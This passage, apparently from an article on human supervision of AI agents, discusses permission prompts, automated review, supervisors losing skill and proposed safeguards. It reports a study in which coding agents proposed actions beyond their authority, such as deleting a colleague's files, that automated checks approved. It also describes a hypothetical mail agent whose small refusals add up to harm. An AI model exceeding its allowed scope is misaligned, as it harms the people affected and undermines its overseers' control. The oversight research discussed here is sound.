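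Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also said the early version of auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had been skipping all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. To follow this advice, users have to know which changes are high-stakes and whether they review carefully.

### Losing the skill to supervise

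Automated review may also make users less competent over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that using agents weakens the abilities that supervision depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": operators get less practice as machines do more, but they still have to step in when something unusual and difficult happens.

The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28% of examinations. After it was introduced, they found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, but it measured what experienced people could do once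 the AI was switched off.

The other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found reduced connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with a language model. But people may just think less about a task when something else is doing it, without losing the ability to do it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reviews of students who rely too much on chatbots, and personal accounts such as that of Benn Gooch, a doctor who gave up AI note-taking. The mathematics experiment Koch describes is stronger evidence because it compared students who had practised with and without a chatbot, but those students were still learning.

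None of these studies followed people who supervise agents to see whether they caught fewer errors over time. The claim is plausible, especially for people who stop doing a job themselves, but nobody has measured how much skill an agent's users lose, or how quickly.

Users may lose little useful practice when automated review replaces permission prompts, since approving nearly every prompt teaches them hardly anything about the job. They lose much more when they hand over the job itself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The lawyer's self-assessment could also be out of date, because it rests on years of drafting contracts, which the lawyer no longer does. Ordinary work wouldn't reveal the change, since most of the AI's contracts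 would be fine.

Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize that if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents could learn to produce confident, simplified summaries, which would make supervision even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Another objection is that better-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues say this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. But even if some mistakes are inevitable,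 they could become less frequent. Rarer mistakes would do less harm in total, though each one might be harder to catch.

### What builders and employers could do

Mitchell and colleagues want the companies that build agents to ask for people's attention less often and make better use of it. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work, let software check whatever doesn't need human judgment, and then show all the changes together. Employers could have staff regularly do the job without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They could also make sure whoever approves the work doesn't gain from approving it, and stop rewarding staff for sheer output. Employers could monitor how closely staff review the work, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance.

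Passi and Singh make three recommendations to builders. Users should be able to click on part of a result and see the steps that led to it. They should get practical controls for limiting the agent, with clear guidance on what each setting does. And the product should show people what they need to know instead of everything it has recorded. Employers should secure the right to inspect an agent's records after a failure. They should also give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop the agent, and share the work of supervision across teams and the wider organisation.

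Samir Passi worked on both of these proposals, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Most of the proposals apply older research on automation to agents and still need to be tested with agents. They would still correct an unfairness, since a user can't build a readable record or create time to read it.

Some of the proposals also depend on knowing how competent the user is. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed records, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries. The product would have to determine whether the user is an expert or a novice, by asking or by testing. The proposals for employers don't help the owner of a private mailbox, who has no colleagues to rotate with and nobody to arrange training.

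### What is left for the user

Even with good limits, an automated reviewer and a helpful employer, the user has to say what they want, set any limits specific to the job, and judge the result.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show how much permission checking depends on users saying what they want. They gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks with requests that left some limits unstated. One request was to delete old experiment files, but it didn't say that only the user's own files could be deleted. An agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automated check approved it. Of the 143 actions that went beyond what was allowed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Using stronger AI models for the checks didn't consistently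 help.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request to state the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which part of the system.

| Product | Excessive actions approved: original request | Excessive actions approved: limits stated | Acceptable actions blocked: original request | Acceptable actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
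| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an action that exceeded them. Adding a sentence that stated the limits made more difference than using a better model.

But Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits first. The researchers didn't test partial or mistaken instructions, and they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks, so everyday requests may leave out less. The owner who asks an agent to delete old mail from senders they never answer has left out an exception for the insurer, and will add it only if they think of it. An agent could ask when a request is unclear, but the researchers didn't measure how often it would have to, and too many questions would tire users just as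 permission prompts do.

Users don't always set limits well when a product lets them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad they allowed almost anything, so auto mode ignores those broad rules. Anthropic doesn't say whether the users knew this and accepted the risk. Some may have thought they were approving one familiar program, without realising how much it could do.

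Passi and Singh observed biologists who disagreed about how much of their method to spell out for an agent. Brief instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, but writing detailed ones meant doing part of its job. A user therefore has to know which details matter, and someone new to a job is least likely to know.

Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision. No rule in the mailbox table would stop this, because declining a meeting is a minor action that she can reverse. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down her purposes, limits and priorities, and when the agent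 must consult her, then inspect what it did and revise the document. She wouldn't have to watch every step, but she would still have to notice that most of the refused meetings were with students who needed supervision, and care enough to change the instructions.

Judging a finished result can take even more specialised knowledge. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher knew that the left and right legs alternate when a fly walks, so he checked that their lines on a graph did too. He also knew that the graph could look plausible even if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen when data moves between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

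A person who has never heard of this problem wouldn't tell the agent to avoid it and wouldn't look for it afterwards. Kruger and Dunning's dual burden could therefore affect users who never see a permission prompt, because they would need the same missing knowledge to set the right limit and to notice that they hadn't set it.
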